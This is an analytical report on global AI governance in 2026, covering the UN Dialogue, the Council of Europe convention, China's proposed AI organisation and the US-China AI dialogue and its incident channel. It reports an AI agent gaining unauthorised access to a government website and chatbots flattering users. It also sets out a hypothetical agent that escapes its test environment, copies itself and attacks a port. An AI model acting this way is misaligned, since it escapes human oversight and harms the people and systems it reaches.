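The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, researchers and civil society. It covered AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, human rights and oversight.

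Its most substantial document was the scientific panel's preliminary report. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the summits' International AI Safety Report, chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. It also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe mental health problems. The chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

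The preparations drew more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This helps explain why a forum of nearly every state tends to talk about access. Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, but many are short of computers and trained staff.

The Dialogue produced no agreement, and its mandate didn't allow it to. Guterres used it to propose a child safety pledge and to urge that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030, but neither proposal is binding. At a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised later that month, several specialists were still optimistic. They valued the panel's report for extending the UN's work beyond capacity-building into safety, and some saw the Geneva talks as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape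 AI governance. Others found the talks abstract and the next steps unclear.

The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, but the panel's members serve until February 2029. The General Assembly will decide what happens to both when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in autumn 2027. If it doesn't renew the Dialogue, the panel will keep writing reports without the forum that was supposed to discuss them.

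### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The Council of Europe took the slower route of a treaty. Its members negotiated a framework convention on AI with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024).

A party to the convention must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These should include monitoring, written records and, "where appropriate", testing before a system is first used. People whose rights an AI system may significantly affect must be able to get enough information to contest its decisions, and must be able to complain to an authority. Each party must also set up independent oversight at home, report to the other parties within two years of joining,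 and consider whether certain uses need "a moratorium or ban".

Governments have a lot of freedom in how they implement the convention. They may "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing laws can count. The Council of Europe (2024) adds in its explanatory report that guidance and other non-binding measures can also count, and that the treaty creates no new human rights. A country with strong privacy and anti-discrimination laws might therefore comply without changing much.

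The duties also vary with who is using AI and for what purpose:

| Activity | How the convention applies |
|---|---|
| Public authorities, and companies acting for them | In full |
| Other companies | The party must "address" the risks, either by applying the convention's rules or by other suitable measures |
| Research on systems not yet available for use | Exempt, unless testing could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law |
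| National security | A party need not apply the convention |
| National defence | Outside the convention |

The provision in the second row was a compromise about how far a human rights treaty should reach into business. Each party must declare which option it has chosen, and under the explanatory report, voluntary measures may be enough. In the first declarations, Norway said it would apply all the main obligations to private companies, the EU said it would do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine said it would take "other appropriate measures", which it did not specify.

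Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the vagueness of the duty on companies, since private firms develop so much of the technology, and calls the national security exemption "blanket". That word is a little strong, because the convention still covers ordinary police work and dual-use systems that governments use for purposes other than national security. Security services must also still respect international law. But no court under the convention can overrule a government that claims the exemption. Parties are supposed to settle disputes by negotiation, and there are no penalties.

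### Who has joined, and whether the convention is in force

The Council of Europe's AI convention was not in force in early December 2026. It takes effect at least three months after it has five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. On 23 October the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification doesn't count towards the three. Even if four more ratifications had followed within days, the convention could not have taken effect before February 2027.

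The Council of Europe counts all the G7 members among the treaty's signatories, though France, Germany and Italy are covered only through the EU's signature. The United States signed on the first day, under Joe Biden, and was still on the list in October 2026. Signing does not bind a country to the treaty's terms, and the Trump administration seems very unlikely to seek ratification, since the treaty embodies the kind of governance it rejects.

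China has not signed the treaty. It took no part in the drafting, so it could join only after the treaty takes effect, and only if every party agreed to invite it. The only binding AI treaty will therefore almost certainly take effect without the United States or China. It may still help people who are refused a loan or a benefit because of a badly designed system, which is closer to what its drafters intended.

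### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

In Shanghai in July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at the summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for countries to work together on innovation. They present China as a partner that will help others build their own AI industries and narrow the "intelligence gap". The headquarters would probably be in Shanghai.

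According to DENIC's survey, the organisation's statutes, membership and mandate were still unclear in mid-2026, although Vladimir Putin had endorsed the idea in May. In July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement at China's annual AI conference. Speakers at the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised pointed out that the signatories were concentrated among large emerging economies, with no Western countries and few African ones. They thought the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments, and that China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

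Tanner and colleagues see the organisation as part of a Chinese attempt to build alternative institutions for AI. Chinese analysts deny that it is a rival bloc. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Yao (2026) calls the organisation a platform for the Global South and says the UN should remain the main channel for governance. Yao argues that the world should avoid "a closed rule system defined by a small number of countries" and blames export controls and technology alliances for dividing it.

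This reply has some merit. The organisation has no known power to make rules, so it isn't competing with the UN as a regulator, and the UN's AI bodies have little money for the practical help that most governments put first. The United States has also gathered its own group. Its Pax Silica initiative to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals had 24 signatories by June 2026, and that month 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring growth through AI. But the organisation has no Western members, and one great power promotes it as an alternative to exclusive clubs, so it will look like a bloc whatever its founders intend. Whether it behaves like one will depend on what it requires of its members, for example whether they must adopt Chinese technical standards in return for help.

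### If a company trained a dangerous model tomorrow

Suppose an American company announced that it had trained a model, and other governments believed the model could help people make a biological weapon. The international bodies would have these options:

| Body | What it could lawfully do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assess the danger in a special brief or its next annual report | No right to examine the model |
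| Global Dialogue | Discuss the case in New York in May 2027 | Cannot negotiate |
| UN General Assembly | Pass a resolution calling for restraint | Not binding |
| UN Security Council | Order every state to act, if it finds a threat to peace | Any permanent member can veto |
| Council of Europe convention | Nothing yet | Not in force |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Bring its members together to discuss a response | No known power over companies |

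The Security Council is the only one of these bodies with real coercive power. Under the UN Charter, it can impose measures such as trade sanctions, which all member states must carry out. It has also made general rules for dangerous technology, as in 2004, when it required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. It could lawfully do something similar for AI models, but the United States and China each have a veto and could use it to protect their own companies.

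The Council of Europe convention would help only slightly even if it were in force and the United States had ratified it. A model still under development would normally fall under the research exemption. Parties would have to share information, "as appropriate", about risks found in research, so other governments could at least ask for it. Once the model was released, the United States would have to address its risks but could do so through voluntary measures. The duty to consider a ban applies to certain uses of AI, not to training a model.

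National governments and the EU can do much more. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The European Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, order it withdrawn from the European market and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But a company could avoid a withdrawal order by never offering the model in Europe, and still use it at home.

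The American government has the most direct power over an American developer. An executive order of June 2026 lets companies voluntarily give it access to a new model for up to 30 days before release, and expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Yet Tanner and colleagues report that the administration put a hold on the release of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, that summer, and that many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance about their access to American models. Chesterman writes that companies decide what to build and when to release it, but that states keep formidable powers over the companies. Foreign governments worried about the model would therefore have to persuade Washington to use those powers, and Washington would have no legal duty to agree.

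## How far have the United States and China agreed on AI?

No international body can order an American or Chinese company to stop work on a dangerous model, so any binding limit would have to come from the two governments. By early December 2026, both had published their agreement on three points: humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, officials should hold a dialogue on AI, and the two countries should set up a channel for AI incidents. These points don't limit what companies in either country may build. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has described a further agreement on military decisions, but neither government appears to have published it.

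### One meeting in Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Officials met for one day in Geneva, on 14 May 2024. The two sides published separate accounts instead of a joint statement. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calls the results "modest".

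In August 2024, after Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing, China said that a second round of talks would be held at a suitable time. No second round took place before Biden left office in January 2025. Neither government has explained why, but the two accounts of the Geneva meeting suggest a reason. Washington had announced beforehand that its technology restrictions were not negotiable, and those restrictions were Beijing's main complaint. After Trump won the November election, China also had little reason to pursue talks with officials who were about to leave.

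### The nuclear statement

Biden and Xi reached the last agreement of the Biden years in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the two presidents had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had each made a similar commitment in 2022, so the new element was China's agreement. Four months before the Lima meeting, Beijing had suspended arms control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

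The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the systems that inform it, such as software that analyses satellite data for signs of an attack. A president with a few minutes to respond might formally make the decision but base it on a false warning from that software. Neither country can check what the other has installed, and the statement isn't legally binding. It also required little compromise, because no leader is known to want a computer to start a nuclear war. Still, it is the most specific statement on military AI that the two governments have jointly affirmed, and both published it.

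### From the gap in 2025 to the Beijing summit

During 2025 the two governments argued mainly about tariffs, rare earths and chips. Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce in South Korea that October, and the Chinese account of their meeting listed AI among the promising areas for cooperation. No AI talks followed that year. According to a Reuters report, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026), the talks planned for September 2026 would be the first official ones of Trump's second term to deal only with AI. They would come 28 months after the Geneva talks.

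The revival began when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced afterwards that the presidents had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not formally announced the dialogue, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it in public remarks. The two governments also described the summit as a whole differently. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) concluded that Washington had emphasized deals, while Beijing had emphasized a doctrine.

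Expectations for the first meeting were low. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, thought the officials might at most agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

Public alarm about AI then grew in the weeks before Xi's return visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) links it to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and to recent cases of AI systems acting without permission. In one case, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, along with Elon Musk, called for stricter regulation of frontier AI. Neither government welcomed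 this at first. Trump called the fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese officials and state-backed media accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of fearmongering to help the United States. Yet by 16 September Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, according to *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

Four days later, Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. They discussed trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry called that week's talks the two countries' first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

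The new talks began as part of trade diplomacy. This helps because the trade officials already meet often and have the attention of both presidents. But a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt talks about AI accidents, and neither Bessent nor He runs an agency that would normally handle such an accident.

### The September texts side by side

The White House published the results of Xi's state visit on 25 September, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its own list the next day, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), where AI comes seventh. The Chinese item on AI is three sentences long, and each sentence has a counterpart in the White House text.

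| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | They agreed to set up a channel for "SI incidents" | They agree to set up a channel for "AI incidents" |

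The texts match closely enough to suggest that officials worked from a common draft. The obvious difference is in what they call the technology. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "artificial intelligence". China's list doesn't mention such an agreement and uses "AI" throughout, as did the Chinese account of the next summit two months later.

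Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, whereas Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The difference could matter in practice, because nothing that has gone wrong so far would be an "SI incident" in the researchers' sense, but a faulty customer service chatbot might be one in Trump's. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that neither the White House nor China explained what would count as an incident.

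The two governments also seem to want different things from the dialogue. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US–China AI dialogue in November discuss?"), a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites a person involved on the Chinese side. This person said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The commentary suggests that they first agree on grades of risk, including what counts as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if one side fails to report. It also calls for other countries to be heard.

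The United States will probably resist the last idea. Michael Kratsios restated the White House's position after the summit, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. The rest of the Chinese list is closer to Bessent's aims, because before the summit the United States had itself proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats.

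### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during the APEC summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an important agreement on military AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement from Bessent. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and then, more narrowly, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

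The narrow version would let a drone choose and attack a single vehicle on its own, provided a person had ordered the operation, but the broad version would not. Armies are developing many weapons that only the broad version would prohibit, so whether the pledge changes anything would depend on its wording.

China's published account does not settle how far the two countries have agreed. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this general statement as Xi's view, not as an agreement, and does not mention military decisions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety.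 It also reported that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition.

The White House does not appear to have published a text on the pledge either. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately. Leaders often agree on things in private that their officials write down later, and Xi had accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons in Lima. But for now the evidence is one American official's recollection in a television interview. His account is also hard to reconcile with the position of American diplomats in Geneva, who were resisting a binding treaty on autonomous weapons that same week. A weaker pledge would conflict less with that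 position, which is a reason to suspect that the narrow version is closer to what the presidents meant.

### Did the dialogue meet in November?

There is no public report that the dialogue met in November, so no participants or results are known. In a speech on 10 or 11 November, Bessent said that the United States had begun a new round of AI dialogue with China and that the two governments were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings of serious incidents, according to *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. The talks were still due on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, after the Shenzhen summit, the Chinese business publication Caixin ran a commentary on what the dialogue should discuss next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), with a note that the next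 exchange was still set for November.

Officials may have met without announcing it. According to Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), Bessent said in September that senior officials would discuss AI risks again in Shenzhen. Both governments could decide that conversations around the summit counted as the promised exchange. Their choice of the word "exchange" rather than "meeting" makes that easier.

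The trade talks suggest, however, that little happened in the AI dialogue. The new US–China trade council first met by video on 13 November, and the next day China's commerce ministry announced the meeting and the subjects discussed (Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of trade council* (2026)). If the AI dialogue had produced something comparable, at least one of the governments would probably have mentioned it.

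### An incident on a Friday evening

The incident channel is still incomplete. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent in California on a Friday evening. The agent gets out of its test environment, copies itself to rented servers in several countries and starts breaking into the computers of a port in southern China. The company notices an hour later and tells the American government.

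Officials in Washington must first decide whether to warn Beijing. The two countries have no agreed threshold for when to do so, as Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The officials have reason to wait, because the company may hope to shut the agent down by morning, and a warning would reveal what the model can do and that its developer lost control of it. The earlier American idea of reporting threats to national security doesn't settle the question, since the agent so far threatens a Chinese port and nothing in the United States.

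If they decide to warn China, somebody in Beijing has to receive the message, and it is the middle of Saturday there. According to EconoTimes, the public statements don't name anyone to staff the channel. Bessent could try to reach He Lifeng, but a vice premier for economic policy would then have to find the people who defend Chinese networks and persuade them that the message is real.

The United States and China haven't agreed on the minimum information that a warning about an AI model must contain. The recipients would want to know which model it is, how it gets into a system and how to recognise its copies. American officials might refuse to share some of this because it would help a rival build or steal a similar model.

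Finally, China has no known duty to reply. It might suspect that the reported accident was a deliberate attack, and stay silent while it investigates. The United States would then not know whether anyone had read the warning or whether China was preparing to retaliate.

Chinese officials have left American calls unanswered in crises before. In April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near Hainan, American diplomats spent hours trying to get Chinese officials to answer the phone. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The equipment worked in both cases. The Pentagon most wants to talk when relations are at their worst, but China tends to treat communication in a crisis as something the other side must earn by its conduct.

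The reverse case is no easier. Bessent complained after Shenzhen that cyberattackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models. Many Chinese models are free to download, so the attackers could be anywhere and the developer might know nothing about them. Washington might want to report every serious attack of this kind through the channel, but Beijing could reply that the incident had nothing to do with China.

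The missing parts would not be very hard to write. The governments could list a few examples of incidents that require a warning, assign an office in each capital to monitor the channel around the clock, and promise to acknowledge messages within an hour. None of this would require either government to slow its AI industry or reveal how its models work, so if they failed to agree on it, a more ambitious agreement would look less likely.

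### The hotline of 1963

Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, which was actually a teleprinter link. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took nearly twelve hours to reach John F. Kennedy in full, and both governments resorted to announcing proposals over the radio. In June 1963 they signed a memorandum in Geneva to create a direct link, which opened at the end of August. It connected Washington and Moscow by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link as a backup. The designers chose writing over speech to give the leaders time to think and reduce the risk of mistranslation.

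The memorandum was in some ways more specific than the AI texts of 2026. An annex set out the routes, the equipment and the exchange of spare parts. Each government had to keep its end working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader. Operators tested the line every hour. But the two governments did not define an emergency or require the recipient to answer. They could leave both points open because few people would have doubted that an approaching nuclear war was an emergency. An AI incident is harder to recognise, and its seriousness may be unclear for days.

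The hotline's best-known success came in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when the leaders exchanged about twenty messages in a week. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft rushing to the ship were going only to help. Soviet commanders who saw those aircraft on radar might otherwise have taken them for a threat.

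A hotline is useful for letting a government explain an action that looks threatening before the other side responds. It works only if the sender wants to avoid a conflict and the recipient is willing to believe the message. It can't prove that the message is true or change what either side wants. Jimmy Carter used the hotline to Moscow in December 1979 to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev defended the invasion in his reply, and the troops stayed for nine years.

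A closer model for AI may be the agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1971, eight years after they set up their hotline, because it specified when they had to warn each other. Each had to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of war.

### Does talking change the competition?

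Optimists can point to the arms control agreements that followed the hotline. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in August 1963, less than seven weeks after the hotline memorandum, and Washington and Moscow agreed on the first limits on their long-range missiles in 1972. On this view, rivals start with the easiest subject, avoiding a war that neither wants, and so learn to negotiate about harder ones. After the Beijing summit, Fudan University (2026) similarly judged the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI to be promising. After the September agreement, China called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

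The hotline and the test ban both followed from the fright of the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline did not lead to the ban, which diplomats had been negotiating since 1958. The arms race continued, and the Soviet stockpile of nuclear warheads grew about tenfold between 1963 and its peak in the 1980s. A hotline makes a competition less likely to end in accidental war, but it may also make the competitors feel safe enough to speed up.

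In the CNBC interview, Bessent said that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against Chinese models. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips for China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said that those restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal could test the two countries' truce. China is also trying to win the AI competition. Bessent said it has ordered few of the American chips it is still allowed to buy because it is building its own.

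The optimists' case therefore rests on what the two countries might discuss later. Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary proposes moving on to what developers must do before they release a system. That would be the first subject on the agenda to affect the competition, because testing takes time and a developer that tests more carefully may fall behind. It would also bring back the obstacle from Geneva, because China would probably want something in return, most obviously chips, which the United States has so far refused to discuss as part of AI safety.

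## Why did the momentum fade?

Analysts have offered six main explanations: rivalry between the United States and China, the change of government in Washington in January 2025, the pursuit of growth and the influence of industry, weak organisation, disagreement about how serious the risks are, and distrust among countries left out at the start. Some explain why the agreements were weak even in 2023, when interest was greatest, and others why the efforts lost momentum afterwards.

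The evidence is strongest for three causes. Rivalry kept governments from agreeing to demanding commitments. Several governments began to push safety off the agenda before 2025 because they wanted growth, and the change of administration in Washington then ended American support for international rules. Weak organisation clearly contributed to the loss of one important promise, but it is only a plausible cause of the wider stall. The same is true of company lobbying, disagreement about the risks and distrust.

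If any of these had been the main cause, particular efforts should have failed at particular times:

| Main cause | What should have happened | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China rivalry | Efforts that need both countries fail from the start, while efforts among allies do well | No agreement limits what companies in either country build | China signed at Bletchley and in Paris, where the open split was between allies |
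| New US government | Efforts that depend on Washington break down after January 2025 | US refusals in Paris and A Coruña, exit from UNESCO, vote against the UN panel | Weapons talks were stuck by 2018, and the summit agenda began to widen in 2024 |
| Growth and industry | Hosts turn gradually towards investment, and costly rules fail first | Investment pledges in Paris and New Delhi, no government risk thresholds | Weapons talks stalled mainly over military interests, and AI company leaders asked for limits in 2026 |
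| Weak organisation | Promises lapse when the host changes, while bodies with permanent staff last | The Seoul thresholds lapsed, while the institutes and the scientific report continued | GPAI and the weapons talks had more structure than the summits and still disappointed |
| Disagreement about risk | Governments agree on research but not on limits, and alarming incidents revive interest | Research continued, and the US and China set up a dialogue amid public alarm in 2026 | Governments acknowledged catastrophic risks in 2023, then dropped the subject as evidence grew |
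| Distrust among those left out | Newcomers stay away or block, while the founders remain committed | Demand for help with skills and computing, China's new AI organisation | Newcomers signed in Paris, while two founders refused |

### Rivalry between Washington and Beijing

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for rivalry as the cause in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House report. They argue that the politics and economics of AI make coordination "close to impossible", and that a lack of foresight did not cause the failure. They describe four barriers: deadlock between the United States and China, weak international institutions, companies that are far richer and better informed than their regulators, and a loss of trust that makes it hard to agree on basic facts.

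The United States and China each hope that a decisive lead in AI would bring a strategic advantage the other could never match, so each thinks slowing down is dangerous. The United States hosts many of the leading companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to restrict them through an international agreement. China can't accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. The rivalry also makes other countries less interested in strict rules, because middle powers worry about losing access to frontier technology and many developing countries depend on the United States or China for it.

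Rivalry between the United States and China explains well why no agreement limits what American or Chinese companies may build, but it explains the timing of the slowdown less well. The United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China on 17 October 2023, and two weeks later both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration. At the Paris summit, China signed the declaration while the United States and Britain refused.

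China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration shows only that rivals will sign a text that requires no concessions. Rivalry could still have blocked agreements that did require them. But if rivalry matters only in those cases, it can't explain why the United States later refused agreements that required no concessions.

Rivalry between the US and China sharpened in early 2025, which makes the causes harder to separate. On 20 January, the day Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model nearly as good as the best American ones. Either event could have hardened American policy before the Paris summit three weeks later. Vance warned the summit about technology from authoritarian governments, but the reported and suspected American objections to the summit's text concerned existential risk, the environment, diversity and the UN, which have little to do with China.

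### The change of government in Washington

In October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and three days later ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Wilkinson and colleagues describe his AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, as an attempt to shield industry from hard regulation. In December Trump issued an order against AI regulation by individual states. The administration was also pulling out of the World Health Organization and climate accords. Its AI diplomacy was part of this wider retreat from international institutions, which helps to explain why it opposed even a UN panel that only writes reports.

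In *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, a commentary for Arab News, the Cairo University economist Nawar argues that the Paris summit lost its momentum without American participation. Washington refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi, which Nawar sees as a consistent policy of accepting voluntary coordination and rejecting anything that might grow into a limit on its freedom.

Trump's return can't explain why the weapons talks stalled, because the United States had helped to stall them under both Trump and Biden. It also didn't start the change in the summits. France had already planned tracks on subjects such as the future of work, innovation and culture when Velasco and colleagues published their first memo on the summits in January 2025. Biden's approach also differed less from Trump's than it seems. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that Biden's executive order emphasised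 innovation and investment and put minimal binding constraints on developers.

Defenders of this explanation could fairly say that the weapons talks are an older dispute about military advantage, on which American policy changes little from one president to the next. They could also fairly say that a wider agenda needn't drive the United States away, since the Biden administration signed in Seoul. A Democratic president would probably have signed the Paris statement too, but the French hosts had already made severe risks a minor part of the summit. The change of government therefore explains the loss of American support much better than it explains the loss of the safety agenda.

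### Growth and the influence of industry

Governments may have neglected safety because they wanted investment or because companies pressed them to, and the evidence for the first explanation is stronger. In November 2023, the month they signed the Bletchley Declaration, France and Germany were trying to weaken the EU AI Act's rules for large general-purpose models. Wilkinson and colleagues report that the two countries succeeded and cited competitiveness as their reason. Britain's Labour government promised to regulate AI and then concentrated on attracting American investment. In 2026 the EU postponed the act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, according to Tanner and colleagues. This shift began more than a year before Trump's return and took place under several governments, so Washington can't have been the only cause.

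The first argument for blaming industry is that it has far more money than its regulators. According to figures collected by Wilkinson and colleagues, industry estimates put capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $527 billion in 2026. The EU allocated €1 billion to implementing and enforcing its AI Act, and Britain committed £100 million over two years to its safety institute. Regulators largely lack the computers and staff to test frontier models independently, so they rely on what developers report or voluntarily show them. The digital industry's lobbying budget in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to a reported $175 million in 2025.

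These figures show that companies had the means to influence governments, but not that lobbying changed a summit text. GPD's *The AI Governance Void* (2026), a commentary by a digital rights group, criticises India's "visible cosiness" to technology companies in New Delhi, but India needed little lobbying to want investment.

Some governments were also willing to fight AI companies. A week after the New Delhi summit, the American government cut ties with Anthropic and designated it a national security risk. GPD explains that Anthropic had refused to remove safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A government that simply served the AI industry would not have done this. Someone who blames industry could answer that a dispute with one company is weak evidence of how much influence the whole sector has, and could cite Chesterman's observation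 that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals.

### Weak organisation

Velasco and colleagues wrote their memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative after a workshop with people who had organised the earlier summits. They regarded Bletchley and Seoul as successes, but thought the method behind them would not last. Each host chose the guests and set the agenda, which largely followed its own priorities, and there was no agreed procedure for choosing the next host. Britain and South Korea had expertise in advanced AI safety that later hosts might lack. Nobody had the permanent job of tracking whether participants kept their promises.

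Unusually, the AI summits began before there was a treaty or permanent secretariat behind them. In climate diplomacy, for example, governments first agreed on a treaty, which created a permanent secretariat to organise the yearly conferences. Starting with conferences made the AI summits quick to set up, but any permanent structure would have to come later, from a larger group of governments with more to disagree about.

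The memo recommended several changes:

- A small core team would stay in place from one summit to the next.
- Members would choose hosts two years ahead, by a vote among bidders, with hosting moving between regions.
- The previous, current and next hosts would plan together over several years.
- A core group would work on advanced AI while a wider group discussed its public benefits. The suggested core had 16 members, including the United States, China, India and the EU.
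- Technical and ministerial meetings between summits would check progress on earlier promises.

The best evidence for this explanation is the lapse of the Seoul thresholds, which nobody had to follow up once the host changed. A small secretariat might not have produced the thresholds, but it could at least have drawn embarrassing attention to their absence.

Other efforts had more structure and did no better. The weapons talks have had formal mandates, chairs and UN support for years. GPAI had a secretariat at the OECD and centres in Montreal and Paris, but still produced little of use. The summits are now planned further ahead. The United Arab Emirates announced in February 2026 that it would host the 2028 summit, as Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* reported. Yet the declaration issued that month was the weakest so far. Some planning also remained improvised. The format,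 date and scope of the Geneva summit were still undecided, according to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*, an account of a meeting with the Swiss organisers before July 2026.

Velasco and colleagues anticipated part of this objection when they wrote that keeping governments committed would matter more than "any specific institutional design". They also thought the loose format had helped to win leaders' support, because each host could shape the summit to suit its own interests. Wilkinson and colleagues go further and argue that better-designed summits can't resolve the conflicts of interest between the main players. The two groups disagree less than it seems, because good organisation can only protect a promise that governments still want to keep.

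### Disagreement about the risks

Wilkinson and colleagues also argue that governments can't agree on rules unless they share a basic assessment of the danger. Trust in media, government and science has declined across democracies, companies have commercial reasons to withhold information about their models, and only a few public institutes can test the claims. Many diplomats who would negotiate an AI agreement still know little about what the technology could do.

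Governments had already agreed about the danger in writing, which makes this explanation less convincing. At Bletchley, twenty-eight of them warned of possible "catastrophic" harm. The International AI Safety Report then gave them more evidence, but the next two summits dealt with the subject less.

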